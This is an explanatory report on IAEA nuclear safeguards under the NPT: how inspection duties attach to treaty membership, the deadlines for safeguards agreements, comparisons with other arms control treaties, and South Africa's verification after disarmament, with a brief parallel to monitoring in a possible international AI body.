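# Accepting Inspections as an Entry Condition: NPT Comprehensive Safeguards, the Additional Protocol and Parallels for an AI Body

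## Nuclear safeguards and the treaty that requires them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspections and other measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Most countries accept its safeguards because they belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and must conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA.

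Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025. The agency also kept almost 1,400 cameras running, bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or door since the last visit.

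### Why the inspectors count material

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a design, conventional explosives, electronics and a good deal of engineering. It also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to measure. They are awkward to police because reactors also run on them.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that splits readily, and the rest is almost entirely uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to a few per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to roughly 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce either. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as low-enriched below 20 per cent uranium-235 and as high-enriched at 20 per cent or above. Plutonium is produced inside a working reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns,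 after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239. Any reactor that uses ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, which a chemical plant can later separate from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing.

Owning an enrichment plant is legitimate, so an inspector who identifies only the type of plant on a site learns little. The useful questions are how much material went in, how much came out, and where all of it is now.

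The IAEA plans that work using a unit called the "significant quantity". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. This amount includes material that would be lost in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA also estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

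| Material | One significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 (bred from thorium) | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| High-enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent, natural or depleted | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
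| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The conversion times rest on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and has the non-nuclear parts of the weapon ready. They help determine how often inspectors must visit. Separated plutonium requires frequent visits because a government that diverted it could convert it for use in a weapon within days or weeks. Natural uranium can be inspected less often.

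Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. At 60 per cent enrichment, that stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is why Iran is commonly said to have had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further.

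Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to treating the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium as the minimum a bomb requires, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, at a cost that member states would dispute. But if 8 kg is too high, a state could divert enough plutonium for a weapon without failing any of the inspectors' criteria. The threshold is therefore a technical estimate, but also partly a decision about how much inspection governments will pay for.

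### The IAEA and its Board of Governors

The IAEA is more than a decade older than the NPT. Its founding Statute, which entered into force in July 1957, gave it two jobs that are in slight tension: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose.

Each member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. A smaller body, the Board of Governors, makes most of the decisions. It approves safeguards agreements, oversees the inspectors and, with the Conference's approval, appoints the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. The Board began with 23 members and now has 35, as Mayhew notes in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology, first overall and then by region. The General Conference elects the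 other 22 for two-year terms, with a quota for each region. Because of these quotas, the twelve member states that belong to no regional group cannot hold a seat.

Most Board decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has not complied with its agreement, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off technical assistance, call for the return of material and equipment that the IAEA or its members supplied, and recommend that the General Conference suspend a persistent violator's rights of membership. These penalties would probably not deter a government determined to build a weapon. The power to impose sanctions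 on every country's behalf belongs to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

The Board has reported Iran to the Security Council twice. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Sending the case to the Council took a separate resolution, as Murphy explains, and the Board didn't pass it until 9 September 2026. Twenty-three members voted for it, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia's and China's opposition will probably matter more in the Council, where each has a veto.

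The case is a messy test of the system because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding, the United States soon joined in, and inspectors' access to the damaged plants is now part of a much larger dispute. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Still, the case shows that a majority of the Board can establish a breach and put it on record, while the consequences for the state depend on the permanent members of the Security Council.

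### From single reactors to whole states

Under the IAEA's Statute, a state must sign a safeguards agreement before inspectors can enter its reactors. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* describes this agreement as a precondition for applying safeguards. In the 1960s, governments signed a separate agreement for each nuclear purchase.

The rules for those early agreements are in INFCIRC/66, which is named for its number in the IAEA's series of information circulars. The Board approved it in 1965 to replace rules from 1961 that had at first covered only small reactors. The Board extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to plants that convert uranium and fabricate fuel in 1968. Under the text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, safeguards can begin when the IAEA supplies a project, when two or more states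 agree on a sale or transfer and ask the IAEA to monitor it, or when a state volunteers an activity of its own.

In each case the safeguards apply to a particular item and whatever it produces. Suppose a country bought a reactor from abroad under an INFCIRC/66 agreement. Inspectors could follow the fuel through the reactor, and any plutonium the fuel produced would also come under safeguards. If the same country built a second reactor with its own engineers and uranium, the IAEA would have no right to inspect it or even to be told that it existed. The drafters intended this limit, because they wanted to stop foreign help from feeding military programmes and the second reactor had received none.

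Agreements of this type are still in force in India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the NPT. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the material, facilities and other items under safeguards in those three countries had remained in peaceful activities. That conclusion covers only the listed items, so it is consistent with India and Pakistan having tested nuclear weapons and with Israel being widely believed to have them.

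INFCIRC/66 agreements apply safeguards to specific items, while the NPT applies them across a state's peaceful nuclear activities. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in those activities, wherever the material came from, including material in reactors the state built itself. NPT safeguards are narrower in one respect, because they exist to verify that material does not go into nuclear explosives, whereas an INFCIRC/66 agreement rules out any military use of the item. Under the NPT, a state may therefore, under conditions, take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine.

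### The bargain in the NPT

The treaty is an exchange, set out mainly in four articles. Article II commits the non-nuclear-weapon states not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards so that others can check that they comply. In return, Article IV protects every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI obliges all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

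The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council qualify, and no other country can qualify by testing a device later. The treaty requires all other parties to accept safeguards.

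Countries with large civil nuclear industries feared that inspections would burden their companies and leave competitors in the nuclear-weapon states untouched. Partly to calm that fear, each of the five nuclear-weapon states has concluded a voluntary offer agreement. The state lists civilian facilities or material, and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard. The agreement allows the state to withdraw material later. According to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered ten selected facilities across the five countries. Safeguarding these facilities may make the system look fairer, and perhaps gives inspectors practice in advanced plants, but it does not limit any country's weapons.

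Safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states rest on two agreements. The first is the comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), which Article III of the NPT requires and which covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The state declares its material, and the IAEA checks the declaration through records, measurements and inspections.

The second is the Additional Protocol (AP), a further agreement based on a model the Board approved in 1997. It gives the IAEA more information and wider access, mainly so that inspectors can look for undeclared activity, meaning nuclear material or work that a state should have reported but did not.

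According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, 182 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force by the end of 2024, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Three non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA could not draw any conclusions about them.

A country takes on the duty to accept comprehensive inspections by joining the NPT. The IAEA carries out the inspections, but its membership is separate. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA and vote in its General Conference, but do not have to accept comprehensive inspections. Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu are not IAEA members, according to NTI's list, but must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the agency because they are parties to the NPT.

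The founders of an international body for advanced AI would face a similar choice. If the body required members to declare their computing capacity and accept monitoring, its founders would have to decide whether a state must do so before it joins, soon afterwards, or only when it wants something in return. The NPT makes inspection a term of joining, and more than fifty years of experience with it can help them understand what that means in practice and what it has achieved.

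## A duty that begins after joining

A government joins the NPT by depositing an instrument of ratification or accession in Washington, London or Moscow. Article IX, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, opens the treaty to "all States", and the treaty now enters into force for a new party on the day of deposit. No committee examines the applicant, no existing member votes on it, and nobody checks whether inspectors have ever visited its reactors.

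On joining the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under Article III.1 it "undertakes to accept safeguards" on the terms set out in that agreement. Article III.4 adds that the state "shall conclude" the agreement and gives it eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring it into force. Until then the NPT itself gives inspectors no right to enter. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a history by an Egyptian delegate to the negotiations, stresses that safeguards do not begin automatically and that the state has to approach the agency. It must do so even if it has no nuclear material. Accepting inspection is therefore a duty of NPT members, and a state can join without first showing that it will comply.

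Such openness was unusual. According to Shaker, multilateral conventions under the United Nations usually admitted only states that met certain requirements. The NPT's drafters copied their clause from the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and the US ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, warned that it should not become a precedent for other treaties. The drafters also named three governments to receive the documents states submit to join, because the three disagreed about the status of East Germany and the People's Republic of China. A state could therefore join even if one of the three did not recognise it.

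Lawyers disagree about how much Article III.1 adds to Article III.4. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) reads Article III.1 as a duty both to conclude and to implement a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). Dan Joyner, a legal scholar, argues in Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) that Article III.4 contains the operative obligation, and that the earlier paragraphs only describe the kind of agreement a state must conclude. He reasons that a separate promise to obey the safeguards agreement would be redundant because treaties already bind their parties. That seems a weak reason to discount the words "undertakes to accept safeguards", since treaties often contain redundant provisions. The dispute bears on whether a state that violates its safeguards agreement also violates the NPT. Under both readings, a state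 that never concludes an agreement is in breach of Article III.

### Joining the NPT, joining the IAEA and accepting inspectors

Joining the NPT is legally separate from joining the IAEA and from bringing a CSA into force. A state joins the IAEA by accepting the agency's Statute, after the Board of Governors has recommended and the General Conference has approved the state's membership. It brings a CSA into force by negotiating a text with the IAEA, obtaining the Board's approval and completing its own constitutional procedures. Comprehensive inspections can begin only once the CSA is in force.

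India, Israel and Pakistan have joined the IAEA but not the NPT, and IAEA membership alone carries no duty to conclude a CSA.

Equatorial Guinea is the reverse case. It acceded to the NPT on 1 November 1984 and so has been obliged to conclude a CSA for more than forty years. In early 2026 the IAEA's legal office still listed it as a non-member that had not concluded a safeguards agreement. It did join the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 2003, so it does not avoid nuclear treaties in general. Its duty to accept inspections doesn't depend on IAEA membership, but the duty alone has not led to any inspections.

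North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and the NPT in 1985. It left the IAEA in June 1994 during a dispute over inspections, but its safeguards agreement stayed in force, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records. An NPT safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state remains a party to the NPT, so leaving the agency does not end it.

### Four possible entry rules

The founders of an inspection regime can attach inspections to membership in at least four ways.

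| Entry rule | Likely number of joiners | Time a member can spend without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before entry: a state joins only once inspectors are at work | Lowest, and slow to grow | None |
| Inspection at entry: the inspection rules bind the state from the day it joins | Lower than with a deadline, because governments must accept the rules in advance | None in law, though the first visits take time to arrange |
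| Duty with a deadline: a state joins, then has a fixed time to accept inspections | High | Until the deadline, or longer if the state misses it |
| Encouragement only: members agree to support inspections | Probably the highest | Unlimited |

These estimates assume that the benefits of membership stay the same. If only members could buy reactors, for example, more governments would accept a strict entry rule.

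Inspection at entry requires the founders to settle the rules before anyone joins. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, with its inspection rules in an annex to the treaty. The NPT leaves the details to a separate agreement and sets a deadline. The later treaty banning nuclear weapons does the same for former nuclear-armed states that join, with identical periods of 180 days and 18 months, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

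Inspection before entry looks best in the last column of the table, but that column includes only members. Under that rule, a government still preparing for inspections cannot join, so it has not yet promised to forgo nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, it makes that promise on the day it joins, even if nobody can verify compliance for some time.

Shaker counted 64 non-nuclear-weapon parties with the required agreement in force by August 1979, nine years after the treaty entered into force. More than 100 such states had joined by then, judging by the dates in the James Martin Center's list of parties. If the treaty had required inspection before entry, over a third of them might still have been outside it. This is an upper estimate, because some would presumably have moved faster in order to join.

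A state can also choose the stricter order and settle its inspection terms before it joins. The non-nuclear-weapon members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, signed the NPT but delayed ratification until they had negotiated acceptable inspections. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all ratified on 2 May 1975. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, explains that the delay gave them bargaining power because they could refuse to ratify if they disliked the terms. A rule requiring inspection before entry would give the same bargaining power to every important state that had not yet joined.

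### How Article III took shape

Goldschmidt recounts in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that talks on the treaty began in 1965, following China's first nuclear test in October 1964. The United States submitted a draft in August 1965. Under its safeguards article, every party, nuclear-armed or not, would "cooperate in facilitating" IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards on peaceful nuclear activities. The head of the US delegation conceded that this set out a line of policy and not a precise obligation, so in the terms used above it was only encouragement. The Soviet draft of September 1965 had no safeguards provisions. Shaker attributes this to a wait-and-see approach, as Moscow had supported IAEA safeguards since 1964.

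In November 1965 the UN General Assembly voted 93 to 0, with five abstentions, for a treaty "void of any loopholes" and with "acceptable and workable provisions" to make it effective. The resolution did not mention the IAEA. When the two superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left Article III blank, mainly because of a dispute over Euratom's own inspectors.

The diplomats who made the breakthrough had no authority to do so. Bunn, who led the American side in informal talks in Geneva, drafted an article from earlier US texts, IAEA documents and the 1967 treaty that created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America. He and Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near the city. Once the two sides had revised the text, the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as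 an American one. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* fits this account well. It describes a "Soviet draft" of Article III that the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, had not yet discussed with Moscow, so a historian relying on that cable alone would probably misidentify the author.

After further changes by the NATO allies, the two governments presented the article on 18 January 1968. It now said that non-nuclear-weapon states "shall conclude" agreements, and included deadlines similar to those in the Latin American treaty. Romania proposed amendments, but the text did not change again.

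Bunn mentions no proposal to make working inspections a condition of entry, so one has to infer why the negotiators chose a duty with a deadline.

The desire for wide membership has the best evidence. While Article III was still unsettled, the United States sought a treaty with "the widest possible acceptance", according to a guidance document at the National Security Archive. The debate over how many ratifications should bring the treaty into force is further evidence. Nigeria wanted a majority of UN members. Spain suggested sixty states, at least twelve of them with power reactors or uranium deposits. The United States wanted a number high enough to matter but low enough to avoid undue delay. The negotiators settled on forty states of any kind plus the three governments that would receive the documents.

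But an easy entry rule could attract only governments that were willing to give up nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi opposed the treaty because she wanted to keep the option of producing nuclear weapons, with China and Pakistan as neighbours. A grace period for inspections would not have met that objection.

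Equal treatment is a weaker explanation for why the duty begins after joining. The 1965 American draft put the same weak duty on every party, but the final article puts a firm duty on non-nuclear-weapon states alone. In December 1967 the United States and the United Kingdom tried to calm resentment by offering to accept safeguards on their own nuclear activities, except those related to national security. The final rule does treat all non-nuclear-weapon states equally, but a rule requiring inspection before entry could have done so too.

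A third explanation is that the treaty could not have required a finished agreement in 1968 because no model for one existed. This explains why early members were late better than it explains why the drafters gave them time. An IAEA committee did not agree on the model text until March 1971, a year after the treaty entered into force, and the drafters did not foresee this. Shaker infers from the deadlines that they expected the IAEA's existing safeguards system to apply, and the US State Department thought eighteen months sufficient because the agency had already negotiated many agreements. The drafters did know that the Euratom states had not yet accepted any particular form of IAEA inspection. A separate agreement allowed the treaty to go ahead while the argument over inspection continued, which also served the aim of wide membership.

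### An agreement to agree

Article III.4 is a promise to make another agreement. International lawyers distinguish a promise to negotiate an agreement (*pactum de negotiando*) from a promise to conclude one (*pactum de contrahendo*).

A promise to negotiate is the weaker commitment. In Bolivia's case against Chile over access to the Pacific, the International Court of Justice (2018) held that a duty to negotiate does not include a duty to reach agreement. Mik (2020), in *Pactum de Negotiando and Pactum de Contrahendo as International Obligations*, shows from earlier cases that a state still fails in this duty if it insists on its own position without considering any change, breaks off talks without justification or causes abnormal delays. A state that avoids all of these has met the duty even if the talks fail.

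A state that promises to conclude an agreement must do more than negotiate. Mik argues that where a treaty sets a date, the duty is an "obligation of result", so a state that has no agreement by that date is in breach, however sincerely it negotiated. He also argues that concluding an agreement must mean bringing it into force, since a signature alone could leave the promise without effect. The wording of Article III.4 settles both points, since the state "shall conclude" the agreement and the deadline applies to entry into force.

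By contrast, Article VI, on disarmament, commits parties only to negotiate and sets no date for a result. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the duty to negotiate aims at a precise result, nuclear disarmament, but Mik does not think the remark turned that duty into a promise to conclude a treaty.

Some lawyers doubt that a promise to conclude an agreement is a useful category. Ulrich Beyerlin, whom Mik quotes, observed that no international tribunal had ever recognised an absolute "agreement to agree". A promise to accept unknown terms would be hard to enforce. The NPT is a stronger case than most because Article III.1 already specifies the purpose of the safeguards and the material they must cover, and the 1971 model text supplies most of the rest, so a state has little left to negotiate.

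A state still needs the IAEA's cooperation to conclude an agreement, and the IAEA is not a party to the NPT. Shaker therefore thinks that critics should excuse some early delays, and he would count the time allowed from March 1971, when states first had a text to negotiate from. He calls it obvious that, after that date, a state is in breach if it has not concluded an agreement by its deadline, even if it is still negotiating. He adds, though, that late agreements had caused no serious problems by the time he wrote.

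No institution is responsible for declaring the breach. The IAEA's Board can find that a state has violated its safeguards agreement, but it has nothing to measure a state's conduct against if the state has no agreement. The NPT does not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes between its parties, as Joyner notes on Arms Control Law, so a complainant would need another legal route to the court. If a court found a material breach, general treaty law would allow the other parties to suspend the NPT in their relations with the offender, which could release the offender from its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

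## Deadlines for putting inspections in place

Article III.4 allows eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring a safeguards agreement into force, and it also sets a deadline for starting them. According to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), the original parties had to begin negotiations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force on 5 March 1970, which gave them until 1 September 1970. A state that joins after that date must begin negotiations no later than the day it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession.

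Ireland ratified the NPT in 1968 and was a party from the day the treaty took effect. It had until 1 September 1970 to open negotiations and then eighteen months, until 1 March 1972, to bring its agreement into force. Equatorial Guinea joined on 1 November 1984 and had to open negotiations by that day, so its deadline for bringing an agreement into force was 1 May 1986.

The original parties therefore had almost two years, but the model text did not arrive until March 1971, which left them only one year to use it. The first CSA entered into force in 1972, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound* (2022).

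The treaty doesn't define the start of negotiations. On a literal reading, a state that began early would face an earlier deadline, and a state could escape the eighteen-month limit by never beginning. It makes more sense to count from the last day on which the state could lawfully have begun.

### From the first letter to the first inspector

Several things have to happen before an inspector arrives, and most of them depend on the state.

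| Stage | Who can hold it up | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening negotiations | The state | 180 days for original parties; the day of joining for later ones |
| Agreeing the text | The state or the IAEA's staff | None of its own |
| Approval | The IAEA's Board of Governors | None of its own |
| Signature | The state or the Director General | None of its own |
| Ratification and notice to the IAEA | The state's government or parliament | Eighteen months from the start of negotiations |
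| Initial report on nuclear material | The state | 30 days from the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| First inspection | The state or the IAEA | No date in the NPT |

In an IAEA guide for governments (2011), the early stages look easy. The state writes to the agency that it wants an agreement and asks the staff to put the draft before the Board. Because the draft follows a standard text, there may be little to negotiate beyond this letter. Once the Board has approved the draft, the foreign minister can sign it. The state chooses whether the agreement enters into force on signature or later, when the government notifies the IAEA that it has met its domestic legal requirements.

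The Board is unlikely to cause a long delay. An earlier version of the IAEA's guide, from 2002, lists the Board's usual meeting months as March, June, September and December, so a state that just misses one meeting waits about three months for the next.

The same guide lists each late state's progress as of September 2002, when 47 NPT parties had passed their deadlines without a comprehensive agreement in force. Thirty-three had not reached Board approval. The Board had approved texts for Equatorial Guinea and Tajikistan, but neither had signed. The other twelve had signed but had not completed the domestic steps needed for entry into force. Slow work at the IAEA may explain some of the 33 cases, but probably not many, because a standard text was available.

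If Article III.4 had set a deadline for signature, those twelve states would all have complied, even though their agreements gave the IAEA no right to inspect. Even after an agreement enters into force, inspectors may not yet have entered a plant.

The state must first report its material and accept the inspectors the IAEA proposes. Under the model agreement in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a government may object to a particular inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

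The two sides must also write "subsidiary arrangements", which set out how the general procedures will work in practice. Under the model, the target is 90 days after entry into force, though the two sides can agree on a later date. The IAEA may apply safeguards to the material in the state's inventory as soon as the agreement is in force, even if these arrangements aren't finished. But the IAEA draws up that inventory from the state's initial report, so a state can still hinder safeguards by reporting late or badly.

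### What happens when the date passes

The NPT has no procedure for a state that misses its deadline. It provides for no extension or penalty, and the state keeps all its rights as a party. The state must still conclude an agreement, and one concluded years late has the same legal force as one concluded on time. North Korea, for instance, joined in December 1985 but did not bring its agreement into force until April 1992.

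Article III.2 does disadvantage a state without safeguards, because it forbids all parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards. But that ban applies from the day the state joins and gets no stricter when the eighteen-month deadline passes. A government with no reactor and no plans to buy one therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring the deadline.

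### Deadlines in other treaties

Other arms control treaties differ in how much time they allow and in what a state must have done by the deadline.

| Treaty | What must happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Safeguards agreement in force | 18 months from the start of negotiations |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone | Safeguards agreement in force | 180 days from ratification to open negotiations, then 18 months |
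| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Safeguards agreement in force, for a non-nuclear-armed state that lacks one | 18 months from the treaty's entry into force for that state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declaration of weapons and relevant industry | 30 days from entry into force for that state |
| INF Treaty (1987), on US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors finish checking the declared missile sites | 90 days from entry into force, starting after day 30 |
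| New START (2010), on US and Russian strategic weapons | Inspections may begin | 60 days from entry into force |

The Treaty of Tlatelolco excuses a state that misses its deadline because of unforeseen circumstances or *force majeure*. The NPT's drafters left out that excuse. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the prohibition treaty's eighteen months for a non-nuclear-armed state run from a date that anyone can look up, which avoids disputes over when negotiations began.

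The INF Treaty and New START both had working inspections within about three months of entry into force, far faster than anything under the NPT. New START did so without the baseline inspections that the INF Treaty used to check each side's initial figures. Negotiators had written the inspection rules for both treaties before they entered into force, so no further agreement was needed. Each government was also eager to see the other's bases and could send its own inspectors. Under the NPT, there may be little urgency to inspect a small country without nuclear plants.

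### The chemical declarations of 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better comparison for the NPT because it has a large membership and an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article III of the convention requires each state to declare within 30 days whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, their location and quantity. A separate article requires declarations about industry.

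The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Thirty days later, 31 of the 87 states that owed initial declarations (36 per cent) had submitted them, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). Another 42 declarations arrived between 30 May and the end of the year, 41 of them late, by up to seven months. On 31 December, 32 of the 105 member states had still sent nothing, though some may have joined too recently to be overdue.

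Many of the declarations that did arrive were incomplete. The United States filed one in May 1997 but left out its commercial plants because, according to the Arms Control Association, Congress had not yet passed the law needed to apply the convention to private companies. A month is too short to pass such a law, but governments had been able to sign the convention since January 1993 and could have started earlier.

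The figures states reported were often unreliable too. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. For 91 per cent of declared transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals, the OPCW could not reconcile the importer's figures with the exporter's, and in some cases the two differed by a factor of ten or more.

The convention could also have rewarded states for filing on time, but it let members ask to see each other's declarations even if they had not completed their own. The United States and Pakistan both did so while admitting that their declarations were missing or incomplete, and by the end of 1997 the OPCW had sent the United States the information. A rule requiring a state to file its own declaration before reading anyone else's would have been easy to write, and might have led the governments most curious about their rivals to file sooner.

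Still, inspections started quickly. The OPCW had to make its first visits to declared weapons production plants between 90 and 120 days after entry into force, and it visited all 34 in that time. By the end of the year, it had completed 125 inspections in 22 states. Inspectors could start with the states that had submitted declarations because the rules already bound every member.

The missing declarations eventually came in, and by 31 May 2025 Tonga was the only member that had not made its initial declaration on chemical industry (OPCW, 2025). Some states still miss routine deadlines, as three did in October 2025, when reports were due on the next year's planned production of the most tightly controlled chemicals (OPCW, 2026).

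The 30-day limit was a poor guide to when states would declare, but most did so within eight months. The NPT was much slower, with only 64 of its required safeguards agreements in force nine years after it began. This is partly because a declaration is a smaller task. A state can complete one alone, and a state with no weapons and little industry has little to declare, whereas a safeguards agreement requires action by the IAEA, its Board and often a national parliament.

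The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires each member state to file a short declaration about nuclear weapons. By July 2024, all but one of the 69 states that had joined by the end of 2023 had done so, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to submit declarations* (2024). The exception was Grenada, whose deadline had passed in October 2022.

A state may also declare on time but falsely. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons within weeks. The OPCW (2026) reports that its staff then spent more than 11 years asking about gaps and inconsistencies, and have consistently found the original declaration neither accurate nor complete.

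### South Africa: a fast agreement and a slow check

South Africa shows how quickly inspections can be put in place when a government cooperates. It joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, which gave it until 10 January 1993 to bring a safeguards agreement into force. It signed the agreement on 16 September 1991, 68 days after joining, and the agreement entered into force the same day. South Africa submitted its initial report on 30 October and inspections began in November, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

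The South African government had prepared for this. Its officials discussed a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA's Director General on 25 February 1991, more than four months before the country joined the treaty (IAEA 1991). It had also been dismantling a secret nuclear arsenal of six completed weapons and an unfinished seventh. The president had ordered this in February 1990 so that South Africa could join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

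That work was still going on when South Africa joined. Its arms corporation had been melting down the weapons' highly enriched uranium and returning it to the civil atomic energy corporation. The last delivery was on 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement entered into force. The IAEA later audited the records and concluded that all of the uranium had been returned. The gap between joining and inspection let the government finish disarming in private. A government that wanted to hide material could have used the same 68 days, or the full eighteen months, to move it.

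Inspectors had to check whether the declared material was present and whether South Africa had left anything out. The first check was fairly quick. The initial report gave the location and number of items in each plant, and inspectors verified these lists within the first months, according to the IAEA (1995).

Looking for omissions took much longer. In November 1991 the Director General appointed a team of senior safeguards staff to do it. The team concentrated on two enrichment plants and calculated a uranium-235 balance for each. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying it, so:

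uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses and material still in the plant

A shortfall on the right-hand side could mean that someone had removed enriched uranium or had measured badly. If a plant produced 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and misstated its uranium-235 content by 0.02 percentage points, the balance would be wrong by 20 kg, close to the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

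The balances for both plants showed apparent discrepancies, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Managers at the pilot plant, which had made the weapons uranium, had no formal quality control programme for measurements of depleted uranium, which they had considered almost worthless. The team therefore compared the declared output with other evidence, including electricity consumption, equipment records and registers of material going in and out. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s, which made the team's work much easier.

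In September 1992, almost a year after the agreement entered into force, the IAEA said it had found no evidence of missing material or undeclared plants. By then, its team had visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, after receiving information about the site. The team took samples there and found no evidence of a nuclear test.

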